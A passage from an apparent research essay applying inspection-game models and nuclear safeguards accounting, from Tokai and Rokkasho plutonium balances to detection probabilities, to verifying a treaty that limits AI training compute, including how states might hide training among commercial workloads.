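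This test delays detection. In the two-period game, the inspector could raise an alarm after the first period but always waits if early detection has no value. The cumulative test also uses only the first and last stock measurements, so taking stock more often doesn't by itself help against a slow diversion.

### When early detection matters

Avenhaus and Zamir then add a cost of delay, *d*, for each unit that the operator takes in the first period. After both sides see the first MUF, the inspector can raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the operator can complete the diversion or stop.

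The inspector now has an alarm threshold in each period, and a high first reading lowers the second threshold. Beyond such general features, the equations are too complex to solve by algebra, so Avenhaus and Zamir calculate the simplest kind of equilibrium numerically. In it, the operator is either honest or follows a single diversion plan. With an operator's penalty of 2, the results are:

| Cost of delay (*d*) | First-period threshold, in critical masses | Share diverted in the first period | False alarms | Hits |
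|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 50% | 8.0% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 44% | 8.5% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 32% | 10.6% | 40% |

As delay becomes more harmful, the inspector acts sooner and the operator takes less at first, but the error rates change little. The operator never uses its option to stop, because the inspector raises an alarm at any first reading high enough to make the operator stop. Avenhaus and Zamir suspect that every equilibrium has this form but do not prove it, and their results cover only two periods.

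*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) allows for a longer series of thefts that might add up to enough material for a bomb. The inspector has only a limited number of inspections, but each one establishes whether a violation is happening, so the operator can't hide a violation in measurement error.

### When the operator's figures may be false

In these games the operator diverts material but reports its measurements honestly. The IAEA's list of concealment methods also includes false records, such as overstated shipments or understated receipts. False entries can bring the reported MUF back to its normal average.

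Avenhaus and Zamir mention a variant in which the inspector checks some of the operator's data with its own measurements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this problem, called data verification, alongside material accounting. In an example derived here, an operator takes 8 kg and covers 5 kg of it with false entries. On average, the reported MUF is 3 kg, the operator's figures differ from the inspector's by 5 kg in total, and a balance based entirely on the inspector's own measurements shows 8 kg missing. That balance includes the full 8 kg however the operator divides it between false entries and MUF.

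Inspectors can rarely remeasure everything. If 4 of 100 batches have false figures and an inspector checks 10 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the four is 35 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the inspector would have to check 44 batches, and the discrepancy would still have to exceed the measurement error to be detected.

Overlapping records make falsification harder. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson 2009), a report for the US Department of Energy, describes how inspectors at a small German plant copied data from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The charts belonged to the operator, but faking all of them consistently would have taken great effort. In the masking model, each additional record increases the effort that masking requires.

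### A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. It expects the error in a material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant to have a standard deviation of 1 percent. The Rokkasho plant in Japan was designed to process 800 metric tons of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, puts 8 kg at about 0.1 percent of the plant's annual plutonium throughput, which implies a throughput of about 8,000 kg.

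The standard deviation is therefore 80 kg, and a diversion of one significant quantity raises the average MUF by only a tenth of that. A false-alarm probability of 5 percent requires a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. The hit probability is then

Φ(8/80 − 1.645) = Φ(−1.545) = 6.1 percent.

An alarm is almost as likely at a plant where no one has diverted material as at one that has lost enough plutonium for a bomb. If the inspector had put the probability of diversion at 10 percent, an alarm would raise it only to 12 percent.

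Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the public would accept more false alarms in return for better detection. At this plant, accepting more false alarms would help little, since even a false-alarm probability of 50 percent gives a hit probability of only 54 percent. For a 95 percent chance of detection with 5 percent false alarms, either the diversion would have to be about 263 kg or the measurement error would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent. Lyman cites a similar estimate of the diversion needed at Rokkasho, 246 kg, by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

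With these numbers, the balance alone does little to reduce false alarms or diversion in Avenhaus and Zamir's game. Suppose *b* = 1, *h* = 0.2, *a* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1. In equilibrium, the probability of a false alarm is 51 percent and the probability of diversion is 17 percent. If the inspector had no instruments and raised alarms at random, these probabilities would be 56 percent and 17 percent. If the standard deviation were 3.2 kg instead of 80 kg, both would be below 1 percent.

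More frequent balances would reveal a sudden theft. The plant handles about 154 kg in a week, so a 1 percent error is only 1.5 kg and a loss of 8 kg would be obvious. But Lyman notes that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so inspectors have to estimate the stock while the plant runs. A slow diversion is much harder to detect. If the 52 weekly errors were independent, the annual standard deviation would fall to 11 kg, but the cumulative test would still catch an 8 kg diversion spread over the year only 18 percent of the time.

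### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it began operating, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). This was about 3 percent of the total, or 25 significant quantities. The government denied that anyone had illicitly removed the missing plutonium.

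Strictly speaking, the shortfall was a shipper-receiver difference rather than MUF. It was the gap between the plutonium that the spent fuel was estimated to contain and what the plant measured. Such estimates have errors of their own. Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of Tokai's records found biases specific to each type of reactor.

The IAEA already knew that some of the plant's figures were unreliable. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the plant's liquid waste at random. In 1998 the agency told the Japanese authorities that the sampling results differed from the operator's declarations. The agency, the authorities and the operator then studied the problem and improved the measurements.

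The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports the explanation the government gave that April. Of the 206 kg, 106 had gone into liquid waste, 29 had decayed, and 12 were probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes, which left 59 kg unexplained. The science ministry blamed a computational error and said that the IAEA had endorsed its findings. Lyman questioned how anyone could derive such precise figures when the plutonium in the waste and the tubes was so hard to measure.

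The plant had extracted 6.9 metric tons of plutonium, so a 1 percent error that always ran in the same direction would come to 69 kg. A gap of 59 kg therefore looks ordinary, but it is also more than seven significant quantities, so the accounting alone can't exclude a diversion. In January, before the revision, the IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, but it needed other evidence to support that conclusion.

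### Seals, cameras and design checks

The IAEA combines accounting with containment and surveillance measures such as seals and cameras. Inspectors use these to look for signs that someone has opened a container or moved material along an unauthorized route, which does not require estimating a small difference between two large quantities.

Suppose that seals and cameras at the 8,000 kg plant would detect 90 percent of removals, independently of the accounts. Together with the material balance, they would detect 1 − 0.10 × 0.94, or about 91 percent, almost all of it due to the seals and cameras. If the operator had a route they didn't cover, only the material balance could detect the removal, with a probability of 6 percent.

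Inspectors therefore check the design of the plant as well. Ehinger and Johnson report that at Rokkasho the IAEA selected nearly 100 important vessels from the hundreds in the plant and took part in calibrating them. It also recorded the piping with a laser scanner so that later scans could reveal changes. During trial runs, air collected under sheaths inside the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel and distorted the pressure readings, so the operator had to cut the sheaths away. Inspectors could not check every feature, so they concentrated on the most important ones.

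A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study found that better design could make up for weak accounting in a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year. Without the better design, the plant missed the detection goals for slow diversions. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year would need additional capability.

These measures still depend partly on the state's cooperation. Lyman pointed out that Rokkasho's safeguards team credited its success to open cooperation with the operator and the government, which a violator would be unlikely to offer. The IAEA also shares the plant's laboratory with the operator. As of 2005, before the system had been fully tested, he had found no report claiming that it could meet the agency's detection goals.

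Accounting can also catch what other controls miss. At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. The first sign of the leak came from the accounts, but only after eight months.

### What carries over to computing

An AI treaty could also separate the design of the test from the analysis of incentives to cheat. The inspector would first find the best test against each way of hiding prohibited training, then work out how often each side would cheat or accuse. But several assumptions behind the nuclear results do not hold for computing.

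If plutonium is missing from a plant's accounts but has not left the plant, the operator can search for it. By 1994 another plant at Tokai, which made reactor fuel, had a MUF of about 69 kg, apparently because powder had stuck to its equipment. The operator spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. Inspectors can't search for missing computing time this way, because unused hours can't be stored and counted later, and a chip weighs the same after running prohibited training. They can compare the hours available with the hours of declared and idle time, but if these don't match, they have only records to settle the question, so they must protect those records before a dispute begins.

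Chips themselves are easier to account for because they are countable items, like fuel assemblies. Inspectors would need an explanation for any missing chip, regardless of measurement error, but counting chips does not show what they computed.

The cumulative test also loses one of its advantages, because monthly readings of computing have no shared closing stock whose measurement errors cancel in the running total. The errors may even repeat, for example if the inspector misjudges the efficiency of the same customers every month. Suppose a violation adds 5 units a month and the monthly standard deviation is 2 units. Over a year, the violation adds 60 units. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about 7 units, so the violation is easy to detect. If the same error recurs every month, the standard deviation is 24 units, and the violation is 2.5 standard deviations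 in size, the same as in a single month.

Computing also has no counterpart to the 8 kg figure. In Avenhaus and Zamir's model, the operator gains nothing from diverting less than a critical mass, so it only decides whether and when to divert. A treaty can set a legal limit on training, but a smaller run may still produce a useful model, and better algorithms can reduce the computing needed for a given capability. The state therefore also chooses how much to cheat. It may benefit from stopping partway, so the finding that an operator never retreats may not apply.

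The IAEA's 1 percent figure is based on operating experience from the 1970s, and the agency regularly updates its targets for individual measurements. AI monitoring has no comparable record of how accurately an inspector can predict the computing that a declared job needs. The standard deviation in an AI treaty model is therefore an assumption, even though the hit probability depends heavily on it. Much of the variation comes from the customers' work, so better instruments could remove only part of it.

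## Modelling prohibited AI training mixed into commercial work

Much of the error in a data center's readings comes from customers' jobs, so more customers bring more error. A state with a thriving AI industry can therefore hide prohibited training among those jobs without deliberately adding noise.

### Distinguishability and integration

States have managed to limit some technologies that have both military and civilian uses, but not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

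When uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look more closely. When a technology is highly integrated, a close look also reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. The two properties give four combinations:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections |
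| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone." Five of the 29 historical episodes they examine fall there, and only one produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification procedures.

The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban because too many systems built for other missions could attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they would reveal too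 much about American forces and industry.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. An outsider can't tell what an AI system is for without examining its inner workings, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI rather than what they possess, although this means responding only after harm has occurred.

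Their evidence for this forecast is indirect. There are only five episodes, and one concerns motor vehicles, for which the summary of results lists no attempted agreement. They also exclude components such as microprocessors from the data, although an AI treaty would probably work by monitoring chips. They note that most of the excluded technologies would score badly on both properties, but that states have had little to gain from limiting them.

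In a monitoring model, poor distinguishability raises the measurement error for each unit of lawful work. Integration increases the amount of lawful work and gives the inspected state more to lose by letting the inspector reduce the error. O'Neill's game and the masking models omit this potential loss, which changes how the inspector should interpret a refusal. In the earlier example of a nervous inspector, a compliant state would give up as much as 6 for an inspection that no violator could pass. If the inspection would expose trade secrets worth 8, the compliant state would refuse it too, so refusing would not be a sign of guilt.

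### Development and use

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this framework but are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. They agree that controls on AI in general would probably fail. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centers, which satellites could see under construction, and would not be part of the economy until it succeeded. States could also keep their training chips away from the chips that run military AI, so that inspectors of the training chips would learn little about the military ones.

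The disagreement is partly about what the inspector has to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether a finished system is military or civilian, whereas an inspector checking a limit on training has to tell training from other computing. The same finished model can write advertisements or plan an attack, but training it and running it are different activities. AI's poor score for distinguishability therefore doesn't automatically apply to a treaty on training.

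Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect, because states would have little incentive to cheat. In their illustration, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 1/9 chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth 9, the required probability would be one half, and if it were worth more than 10, no amount of assurance would be enough. The low figure depends on their premise that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. A state might well want to be the only one doing less dangerous training, so a treaty that also banned such training would need stronger monitoring.

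Their argument about construction is weaker now that companies have built enormous data centers for commercial reasons. The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. If "dozens" means 30, each run would use about 33,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic, had 470,000 at the end of 2025. A satellite photograph of such a campus shows that it could train a large model, but not whether it is doing so.

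A superintelligence project might need far more computing than GPT-4 did, and would then still stand out. Katzke and Futerman say that control would become harder if developers could spread a run over many sites or do it with much less computing. How well a developer can hide a run therefore depends on its size relative to the lawful work around it.

### Cover that earns money

Unlike masking, commercial work that provides cover earns money, so its cost as a method of concealment is negative. A state would want a large AI industry even if it had nothing to hide.

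A short derivation shows how little the violator has to add. Suppose that a state's commercial computing is most profitable at 20 units, that departing from this level by *x* units lowers the state's payoff by *x*²/20, and that an accusation lowers it by 10. The state runs 1 unit of prohibited training. The standard deviation of the inspector's error is 5 percent of commercial computing, and the inspector sets its threshold so that the false-alarm probability is 5 percent.

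Nearly all the concealment comes from business that the state would do anyway. The hit probability would be 99 percent if commercial computing were only 5 units, but it is 26 percent at the level that maximizes profit. Expanding beyond that level lowers it further, and the first bit of expansion costs almost nothing because profits are flat near their peak. But the extra benefit is small, so the state stops at about 21.4 units, where the hit probability is 24 percent.

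An inspector has little chance of discouraging this kind of concealment. Raising the cost of masking doesn't help if the state isn't masking, and a tax on the commercial work that provides cover would fall on every company with customers. The violation does cost the state the revenue the chips could have earned from customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At $2, using 33,000 H100-equivalents for three months would cost about $145 million, less than 1 percent of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025.

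Compliant states also have customers, so their readings are as noisy as a violator's, and erratic readings don't reveal a violator as they sometimes do with strategic noise. The inspector has to raise its threshold as the industry grows, or it will wrongly suspect more of the compliant states whose companies are most successful. If it kept the threshold that gives 5 percent false alarms at 5 units of commercial computing, it would falsely accuse 42 percent of compliant states with 40 units.

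### The scale effect

The following results are derived here from the formula for the hit probability when the inspector adjusts its threshold. Let *C* be the amount of commercial computing, and let the prohibited run be 1 unit. If the standard deviation of the error is 5 percent of *C* and the false-alarm probability is 5 percent, then

hit probability = Φ(1/(0.05*C*) − 1.645).

This assumes that the inspector makes the same percentage error everywhere, for example because it misjudges the efficiency of software that every site uses. If the errors at different sites are independent, some of them cancel. The table compares the two cases, with commercial computing divided into sites of 5 units:

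| Commercial computing (*C*) | Sites | Hits if the error is shared | Hits if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 2 | 64% | 88% |
| 20 | 4 | 26% | 64% |
| 40 | 8 | 13% | 41% |

The prohibited run is the same size in every row. An inspector initially puts the probability of guilt at 10 percent. With 5 units of commercial computing, a reading above the threshold raises that probability to 69 percent, and a reading below it almost rules out guilt. With 40 units and shared error, a high reading raises the probability only to 22 percent, and a low one reduces it only to 9 percent.

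If a false accusation hurts a state as much as a justified one, deterrence also weakens, because cheating now raises the chance of an accusation by 8 percentage points instead of 94.

Real errors are probably partly shared and partly independent, and the shared part dominates as the number of sites grows. Suppose each site's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 4 percent and an independent part of 3 percent, which combine to give a standard deviation of 5 percent. The hit probability at 40 units is then 15 percent, hardly better than if the whole error were shared.

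The independent column also assumes that the violator divides the run evenly among the eight sites and that the inspector tests the total. If the whole run were at one site, the inspector could test each site separately and catch it about 93 percent of the time, with the same overall false-alarm probability. If the run were spread evenly, separate tests would catch it only 17 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for a test of the total. The violator therefore does best by spreading the run, as the plant operator does with a diversion.

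A violator may have practical reasons not to spread a run so thinly, but the inspector can't count on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that large runs would take place in a few large data centers without a treaty, but that a state violating one would distribute them. It concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

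### Monitoring a growing industry

Suppose doubling monitoring effort halves the variance of the error. To keep the hit probability at 99 percent as commercial computing grows from 5 to 40 units, the inspector has to keep the standard deviation of the total at 0.25 units. With a shared error, the variance grows with the square of *C*, so effort must rise 64-fold. With independent errors, the variance grows only in proportion to *C*, so effort must rise eightfold.

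These figures are for effort per site. If the inspector can reduce the error at all sites at once, such as by studying their shared software more carefully, it does the work only once. If it has to do the work at each site, there are also eight times as many sites, so total effort rises 64-fold even when the errors are independent.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, an industry would grow from 5 to 40 units in a little over two years, and an inspector facing a shared error would have to increase its effort almost sevenfold every year to detect the same training run equally often.

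A treaty could at first speed up the growth of commercial work that can hide prohibited training. If companies had to stop training large models, they would want to sell time on the freed chips to customers. According to Epoch AI, roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training. If that half moved to serving customers, the amount of commercial work available to hide training would roughly double. A treaty could instead require companies to switch off some of the freed chips, which would be easier to check than what the chips were computing.

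The scale effect is milder if the inspector can check individual jobs instead of predicting the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which a data center records what its chips do, proves that the record is accurate, and shows that the remaining chip hours are too few for a violation. If a prohibited run takes 1 unit of computing, the data center would have to account for at least 80 percent of its computing when the total is 5 units and 97.5 percent when the total is 40.

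The inspector could check the record by re-running a random sample of jobs. Suppose the jobs are equally large, a run disguised as ordinary jobs makes up 1/*C* of them, and re-running a false job always exposes it. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false job, the inspector needs 14 checks when the total, *C*, is 5 units and 119 when it is 40. The number of checks grows only roughly in proportion to the total and doesn't depend on how well the inspector can predict customer demand. However, each check may reveal a customer's secrets, which is the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

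### Is a 5 percent error realistic?

The best public estimates of AI companies' computing are much less accurate than the example assumes. Epoch AI estimated how much five developers were using at the end of 2025, and gave a range for each that it thought 90 percent likely to contain the true figure. The last column treats that range as if it came from a normal distribution:

| Developer | Estimate (thousands of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Approximate standard deviation |
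|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 30% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 22% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 31% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 7% |

With a 16 percent error, the hit probability at *C* = 5 is 34 percent instead of 99. The estimates are poorest for Google DeepMind and Meta because outsiders don't know how those companies divide chips between their AI laboratories and other businesses.

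Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing from its spending on cloud services instead of its electrical capacity. The two estimates for the end of 2025 were within about 6 percent of each other, but for the end of 2024 the spending estimate was 32 percent higher than the capacity estimate. Anthropic's computing is even harder to estimate, because its reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, while its electrical capacity was about three quarters of OpenAI's, according to an OpenAI memo.

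Treaty inspectors would do better than this because they could enter the buildings and count the chips. But they would also have to predict how much computing the declared work should have used, and public figures suggest that amount changes quickly. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 77 percent more of this work, an improvement of nearly 5 percent a month. An inspector using a month-old benchmark could be off by the entire error that the example allows.

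The benchmark's error would favor the violator, because an inspector who overestimates how much computing agents need will attribute too much of the total to the declared work. Epoch based its calculation on chip sales and an index of performance, so an inspector who knew which chips each site had could correct much of the error. Improvements in the companies' own software would be harder to track.

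### How companies divide their computing

How a prohibited run compares with the work around it also depends on what companies use their chips for. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6 percent of this went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. The share spent on final training runs was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Without the estimated cost of its video models, MiniMax's share would also be about 12 percent.

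OpenAI's total cloud spending that year was $6.8 billion. The final training runs cost $480 million, about 7.6 percent as much as everything else. If a treaty had banned those runs and allowed the rest, an inspector with a 5 percent error would have had a 45 percent chance of detecting a program of that size. In 2025, OpenAI's spending reached $16.3 billion, which would have reduced the chance of detecting the same $480 million program to 15 percent, or less after adjusting for the falling price of computing.

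A company's research is better cover than its customer work, because many experiments are themselves small training runs. A treaty could remove this cover by also banning research on stronger models. Customer work used half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. If that had been the only lawful use, the hit probability would have been 32 percent instead of 15. But the company could then have moved the idle research chips to customer work, which would have brought the probability back down to 15 percent.

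An inspector also can't rely on a standard split between research and serving customers. Research took about three quarters of OpenAI's spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. That change is five times the error in the example, and it wasn't an attempt to evade a treaty. This suggests that inspectors should ask companies to forecast such changes, because a forecast would make it harder for them to invent an explanation afterwards.

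These figures measure spending, not calculations performed. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between tests. Final runs therefore account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the spending, so they are a little easier to detect than the percentages above imply.

The size of training runs relative to companies' computing fleets will also change over time. Epoch AI observes that the growth of training runs has slowed while companies have kept building data centers, so they now have more computing relative to the size of a run. It expects the growth of training runs to recover, perhaps briefly. That would help an inspector only if the treaty's limit rose too, because under a fixed limit the smallest run worth hiding stays the same size or shrinks, even if the largest lawful runs grow.

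### Who is the violator?

The nuclear models treat the plant operator and the state as one player. In an AI treaty, the violator might be a company acting alone, a government that controls several companies, or a government that uses a company without telling it everything. These cases need different models.

A company acting alone can't change its competitors' readings, so the inspector can compare the company's reading with the average for many similar companies. Suppose again that the error has a shared part of 4 percent and an independent part of 3 percent. The comparison cancels the shared part, which raises the hit probability from 64 to 95 percent for a company with 10 units of commercial computing. The company's government may also want to help catch it, especially if the whole country would face penalties under the treaty.

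A government that controls several companies can defeat this comparison by splitting the run among them in proportion to their size. All their readings then rise by the same percentage, as they would if the inspector had misjudged the software they all use. Comparing them with companies in other countries would still work, provided those companies use similar software and have similar customers.

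More precise measurement cannot help when a government hides the prohibited training from the company whose computers run it. If a government agency buys computing as an ordinary customer, the company truthfully declares the run as a customer's job, and the run adds nothing to the reading. In this case, the model needs a different reading, based on who the customers are and what they are doing.

Such secrecy also reduces the number of people who could report the violation. If 50 people knew about a prohibited run, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be 64 percent. If only 5 knew, the chance would be 10 percent.

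Even without deception, it can be hard to tell whose computing a data center is doing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data center from its competitor xAI, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI says that counting or excluding this work could change its estimates by 10 to 25 percent. The developer may be unable to move those chips to its own research, so it would have difficulty using them to hide prohibited training, though the cloud company might not. A model should therefore measure *C* as the computing that the suspected violator controls.

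This also makes national or global totals less useful. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The five largest developers probably used less than half of them. A training run that needs 33,000 H100-equivalents would use about 0.2 percent of the larger total, and an inspector who knew only that total to within 5 percent would detect the run barely more often than they would raise a false alarm. The uncertainty about installation time alone amounts to 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 120 such runs.

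### When cover fails

A prohibited run is easier to detect the larger it is relative to the lawful computing around it. With a measurement error of 5 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, an inspector catches half of the runs that equal 8 percent of the lawful computing and 95 percent of those that equal 16 percent. For a developer with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, a run caught 95 percent of the time would occupy about 250,000 H100-equivalents throughout the period. This gives some support to Katzke and Futerman. A program ten times as expensive as all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would have taken 29 percent of the company's 2025 spending, and the inspector would almost certainly have noticed it.

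Prohibited training is easier to detect when it is done quickly. If OpenAI had packed its 2024 final runs into a single quarter, they would have equaled about 30 percent of that quarter's other computing, and a quarterly reading would have exposed them. Spread over a whole year, the same runs would have had the 45 percent chance of detection calculated above. A violator can therefore lower its risk of detection by training slowly, but its model will be older by the time it is finished, and lawful uses of AI and everyone's chips will have advanced in the meantime. A treaty can deter some violations just by forcing violators to accept this delay.

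Cover also fails if training has traits that customer work lacks. An inspector could then take a second reading, based on such a trait, in addition to the total. A reading's strength is the number of standard deviations by which a violation moves it. If the two readings have independent errors, their combined strength is the square root of the sum of their squared strengths. At *C* = 40 with shared error, the total has a strength of 0.5, and a 95 percent hit probability requires 3.29. The trait reading would need a strength of 3.25, so the total would contribute almost nothing. In a large industry, an inspector gains much more from one good way of recognizing training than from refining the estimate of total demand.

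One possible sign of prohibited training is steady chip use, since companies try to keep chips busy throughout a final training run. This difference from commercial work may shrink if reinforcement learning, which improves a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success, becomes a larger part of training. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to running the model, as it does when the model serves customers. Denain and Wu therefore assume that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than earlier stages of training.

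Finally, outsiders may be able to estimate commercial demand without relying on the inspected state's declarations. Publicly traded companies must publish accounts and risk prosecution if they invent customers. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai because both had disclosed their computing costs before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. If accounts gave a second, independent estimate of demand as accurate as the inspector's own, averaging the two would reduce a 5 percent error to 3.5 percent. At *C* = 10, that would raise the hit probability from 64 to 88 percent.

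So far, accounts are much less accurate than that. Anthropic spent about $1.50 on cloud computing for every dollar of revenue in 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI cites. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.286 billion, so computing and infrastructure cost about 55 cents per dollar of revenue. The two cost figures may not cover the same things, but the ratio fell by more than half as sales grew rapidly. An inspector who applied the 2025 ratio to the 2026 revenue would have expected Anthropic to need nearly three times as much computing as it paid for, a gap that could have hidden a very large training program.

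## Setting monitoring effort when cheating and concealment respond to it

Even a good instrument does little to deter cheating if the inspector rarely uses it. Inspections take money and staff, so the inspector must decide how often to inspect. The state decides whether to cheat, and whether to conceal it, based on how often it expects inspections. The simplest model of this contest omits concealment at first.

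### How often to inspect

An inspection costs the inspector *k* and detects cheating with probability *d*. The inspector loses *L* if cheating goes undetected. A state that cheats gains *G* if undetected and loses *F* if caught, and a state that complies gets 0. Let *p* be the inspection rate and *q* the cheating rate.

The state is indifferent between cheating and complying when its expected gain equals its expected loss:

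(1 − *pd*)*G* = *pdF*, so *p* = *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*)).

The inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when an inspection costs as much as the loss it can expect to prevent:

*k* = *qdL*, so *q* = *k*/(*dL*).

Without commitment, both conditions must hold, because otherwise one side would do better by changing its behavior. The cheating rate therefore depends on the inspector's costs, and the inspection rate on the state's payoffs. A heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections but no less cheating.

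With *k* = 1, *L* = 20, *G* = 1 and *F* = 3, the figures behind the earlier example of Wittman's paradox, the results are:

| Chance that an inspection detects cheating (*d*) | Inspection rate | Cheating rate | Inspector's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 6.25% | 1.25 |
| 40% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| 26% | 96% | 19% | 3.8 |
| 24% | 100% | 100% | 16.2 |

Jamming that cuts *d* from 80 to 40 percent doubles the rates of both cheating and inspection. When *d* falls below *G*/(*G* + *F*), which is 25 percent here, no inspection rate deters the state, so it always cheats. The inspector still inspects every time, because catching a violation is worth 20 times the cost of an inspection.

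Above 25 percent, the state gains nothing from the jamming because the extra inspections cancel its advantage, and the inspector bears all the harm. Growth in commercial computing can unintentionally do the same harm by making a training run of a given size harder to detect.

Avenhaus applies this kind of model to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, the fines should just cover the cost of the checks. The actual rate of checks was close to the optimal rate in the model, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who recognized the inspectors and avoided them, so each check caught fewer people than assumed in the model.

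### What false alarms add

Suppose that an inspection of a compliant state leads to a false accusation with probability *α*, which costs the state *F* and the inspector *E*. The two rates become

*p* = *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*) − *αF*) and *q* = (*k* + *αE*) / (*dL* + *αE*).

The cheating and inspection rates are both higher than before. The state has less to lose by cheating, since compliance no longer protects it fully, and the inspector has another reason not to inspect. If *α* is 5 percent and *E* is 10, the cheating rate rises from 6.25 to 9.1 percent when *d* is 80 percent, and from 12.5 to 17.6 percent when *d* is 40 percent. The inspection rate rises from 31 to 33 percent when *d* is 80 percent, and from 62.5 to 69 percent when *d* is 40 percent. The lowest *d* at which inspections can deter cheating also rises, from 25 to 29 percent.

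Some cheating would remain even if inspections were free. In Avenhaus's arms control model, which ignores inspection costs, compliance is an equilibrium if the test is good enough and there are no false alarms. With false alarms, some cheating remains, as in Avenhaus and Zamir's game of plutonium accounting.

### What commitment changes

An inspector that can commit to an inspection rate would announce one slightly above 31 percent when *d* is 80 percent. The state would then comply, and the inspector's average loss would fall from 1.25 to 0.31, the cost of the inspections alone. When *d* is 40 percent, the loss would fall from 2.5 to 0.63. Commitment removes three quarters of the loss in both cases, because the loss with commitment is *G*/(*G* + *F*) times the loss without it. Commitment can't help when *d* is below 25 percent.

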